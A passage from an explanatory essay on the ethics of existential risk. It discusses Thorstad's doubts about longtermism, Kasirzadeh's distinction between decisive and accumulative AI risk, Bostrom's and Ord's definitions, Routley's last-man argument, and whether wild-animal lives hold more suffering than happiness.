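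With a 20% risk every century, humanity can expect about 4 more centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5. But if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk falls to 0.1% a century after this one, humanity can expect 800 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 900, a gain 200 times as large. Some longtermists think a well-behaved superintelligence could bring about that safer future, but Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect risk to fall so far and stay so low.

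The objection is strong against claims that preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives, but it is a much weaker reason to put present harms first. A constant 20% chance of extinction per century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, if both harms stop mattering once humanity is gone. At that rate, harm B still comes first if it would start within about 310 years.

Thorstad's *The Scope of Longtermism* raises further doubts. Very large effects on the distant future may be very improbable, the good and bad effects we can't foresee may cancel out, and the actions that would help most may be ones nobody has thought of. For example, a new nature reserve might save a species that later prevents a famine or one that later spreads a disease. Other effects may fade with time, but a species lost this year will still be missing in a million years. Longtermists usually give such losses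 a low priority because few threaten humanity's survival, so their ranking reflects what they value as well as how far ahead they look.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe has to arrive as one event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which something like a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk. In the second type, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

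The time horizon matters a great deal when a danger grows gradually. Suppose a society's yearly chance of collapse is 0.1% in the first year and rises by 0.1 percentage points every year. The chance of collapse within five years is 1.5%, which hardly seems urgent, but within 30 years it is 37%. Nobody could point to the year the danger arrived, because each year was only slightly worse than the last.

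Ecosystems can fail this way too. A shallow lake may stay clear for decades while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn green with algae and stay green even after the farms cut back. Similarly, in Critch's production web, people could reverse each step towards automation until they depended on the machines for food. Most of the damage people have done to nature so far has also accumulated field by field.

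Kasirzadeh's distinction shows how present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, but not that they will. Societies can repair damage, as many did when they cleaned up polluted rivers. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, or whether AI's present harms bring society much closer to them. To show that the danger is more than a possibility, researchers would have to measure whether resilience is falling. Gradual damage gives people more chances to change course than a sudden takeover would.

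### Whose loss counts?

The size of harm B depends on what counts as a loss. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a good future. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines it more simply by the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Neither definition directly refers to the biosphere.

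Machines covering the continents might not be an existential catastrophe under either definition if people flourished in sealed cities. A disease that killed every human but let wildlife recover would be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. Someone who ranks dangers only by existential risk could therefore give the destruction of the biosphere a low priority, except where people depend on it. Ord and Bostrom could still consider that destruction a terrible loss of another kind.

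In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), the philosopher Richard Routley argues that human interests can't be all that matters. He imagines the last man on Earth spending his final days destroying every plant and animal he can, painlessly if possible. The man harms no other people, because there are none and never will be. If only people matter, he does nothing wrong. Yet most people feel that he acts wrongly, which suggests that nature has value that doesn't depend on anyone's use or enjoyment of it.

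Routley also describes a last man who owns a huge complex of automated factories and farms and keeps expanding it. He makes cars from recycled materials, sells them to a dummy buyer and recycles them again, so that output keeps rising. The example is half a century old, and it closely resembles the current fear of a machine economy that keeps growing after it has stopped serving anyone.

The reaction to the last man has other possible explanations. We may dislike his character, as we would dislike someone who slashed a painting that nobody would ever see again. Or we may be thinking of the animals, which have an interest in staying alive. If only plants are left, the second explanation no longer applies, and many people feel less sure. The example shows that an ethics confined to human interests conflicts with a common judgment, but it doesn't settle whether value belongs to animals, to all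 living things or to whole species and ecosystems.

The table shows how three views would judge the two futures.

| What matters for its own sake | People die out and wildlife recovers | People flourish in sealed cities and wild nature is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity and its potential | The worst kind of catastrophe | A loss only so far as people miss or need nature |
| Every creature that can feel | The loss of all human lives, plus many more wild lives, good or bad | The end of nearly all wild lives, good or bad |
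| Species and ecosystems | One species lost and many saved | One of the worst things that could happen |

### Would the end of wild nature be bad for animals?

The lives of wild animals complicate the case for protecting the biosphere for their sake. A female cod can lay about five million eggs in a season. In a stable population, only about two of all her offspring survive to replace her and her mate, and nearly all the rest starve or get eaten soon after hatching. Philosophers such as Oscar Horta argue that if these short lives contain more suffering than pleasure, there may be more suffering than happiness in nature as a whole.

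The conclusion depends on quantities that nobody can measure. If the two cod that survive each have a life worth 10 units of happiness, suffering outweighs their happiness when each of the five million others suffers by more than four millionths of a unit. But if most of the others die before they can feel anything, there may be little suffering. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a well-known mathematical argument that suffering probably predominates. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in it and concluded that the corrected model doesn't support such a general claim.

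Even if suffering predominates in the wild, it doesn't follow that people should welcome a machine economy that paves the land. Someone who wants to help wild animals could support vaccines against wildlife diseases, or research into which animals can feel pain. These steps are small, and people can stop them if they go wrong, but nobody could bring back the biosphere after learning that most of its animals had lives worth living.
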